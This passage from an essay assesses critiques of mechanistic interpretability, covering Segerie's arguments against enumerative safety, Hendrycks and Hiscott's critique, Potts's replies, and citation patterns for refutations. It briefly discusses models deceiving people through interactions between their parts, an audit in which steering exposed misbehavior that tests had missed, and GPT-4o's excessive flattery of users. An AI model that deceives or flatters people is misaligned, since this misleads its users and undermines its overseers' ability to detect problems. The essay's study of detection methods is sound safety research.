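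He mainly criticized enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. He argued that even a complete list wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. A feature for guns could mean that the model recognizes guns, which is harmless. A model can also deceive people without any single feature being suspicious, because deception can arise from how the model's parts interact with each other and with the world.

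| Segerie's claim in 2023 | How specific it was | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A list of features can't show whether a model is dangerous | General argument | Untested, because nobody has a complete list |
| Anthropic's dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, is unlikely to solve superposition | Named a method, but not how it would fail | SAEs distort and miss concepts, but remain in wide use |
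| Most things people want from interpretability are easier without it | Testable, but named no method or task | Simple probes usually beat SAEs at classification |
| Researchers would more likely discover deception by prompting a model than by interpretability alone | Named an event | In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering revealed misbehavior that ordinary tests had missed |

The third claim has held up best, but that verdict depends on what counts as interpretability. Linear probes also read a model's activations, and if they count, the results show one interpretability method outperforming another. Marks doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier, and by his definition Segerie was largely right. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the spirit of the fourth claim more than its wording, because Anthropic's researchers combined steering with ordinary tests.

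Segerie didn't predict absorption, unstable dictionaries or good scores on random networks, which researchers discovered by experiment. His essay doesn't seem to have changed what DeepMind did. He thanks Nanda for feedback, so Nanda knew the arguments in 2023, yet Nanda's team kept working on SAEs until they failed practical tests. The team's later rule of trying the simplest methods first is close to what Segerie had advised.

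Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in AI Frontiers in May 2025, seven weeks after DeepMind's result, so their criticism can't count as a prediction of it. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model that takes up terabytes into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which would mean shrinking it by a factor of about a billion and losing the unusual cases where risks often arise.

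This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a single answer, such as the step through "Texas" that takes a model from Dallas to Austin. Their point about risk still applies, though, because a short explanation of one answer shows little about how the model behaves in unusual cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are less careful about the history. They write that no interpretability finding has stood the test of time, and that saliency maps in general fail the scrambling test. But the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed that test, and the finding that a network tracks an Othello board survived its correction. A 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla is a better example for their argument. Researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task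 changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, and they mention using it themselves, so they too have a competing method.

### Did researchers ignore older failures?

Another complaint is that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies neurons and circuits, gave too little attention to explainable AI, the older field that produced saliency maps. On this view, they adopted a new name and repeated mistakes that others had already documented, so the problems with SAEs should not have been a surprise.

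The evidence is mixed. The scrambling test for saliency maps was more than six years old when someone first reported that SAEs fail a version of it, but Anthropic had already run such a test in 2023. Some people worked in both fields, such as Been Kim, who co-wrote the papers on the scrambling test and the retest of causal tracing. Researchers knew about the older failures but didn't make the tests a routine part of their work.

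In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the inventors of DAS, replies to six skeptical views, but not to this complaint. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built the networks. This is only partly convincing, since nobody designs what a network learns in training.

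He also rejects the claim that interpretability hasn't improved AI models, citing the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for some language models. To support this reply, he counts informal studies of how models behave as interpretability, but he uses a narrower definition when he discusses safety. He says interpretability played no meaningful role when OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's excessive flattery of users, because nobody needed a circuit or a particular set of activations. Yet he also says that informal analysis found the cause, so the repair would have been a success for interpretability under his broader definition.

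Potts concedes that he can't yet point to a success in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behavior in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. He wrote this shortly before Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have given him a partial success to cite.

### Refutations compared with new methods

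The only direct comparison of citations comes from outside interpretability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples had 2% as many citations as the paper. One pair of papers can't establish a typical ratio, and the critique appeared in the journal Distill, which had less visibility than the large conferences. NeurIPS holds negative results to a higher standard of significance and originality than papers on new methods, which can go into the general category.

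Only two of the 16 corrections compared earlier came from university groups that had nothing else at stake. Eight came from researchers who had a competing method or had built on the one they criticized, and who could therefore publish new methods as well as refutations. This may be because refutations alone bring too little recognition. But those researchers also had the skills and often the code to run a good test, so weak rewards may not be why others published so few corrections.
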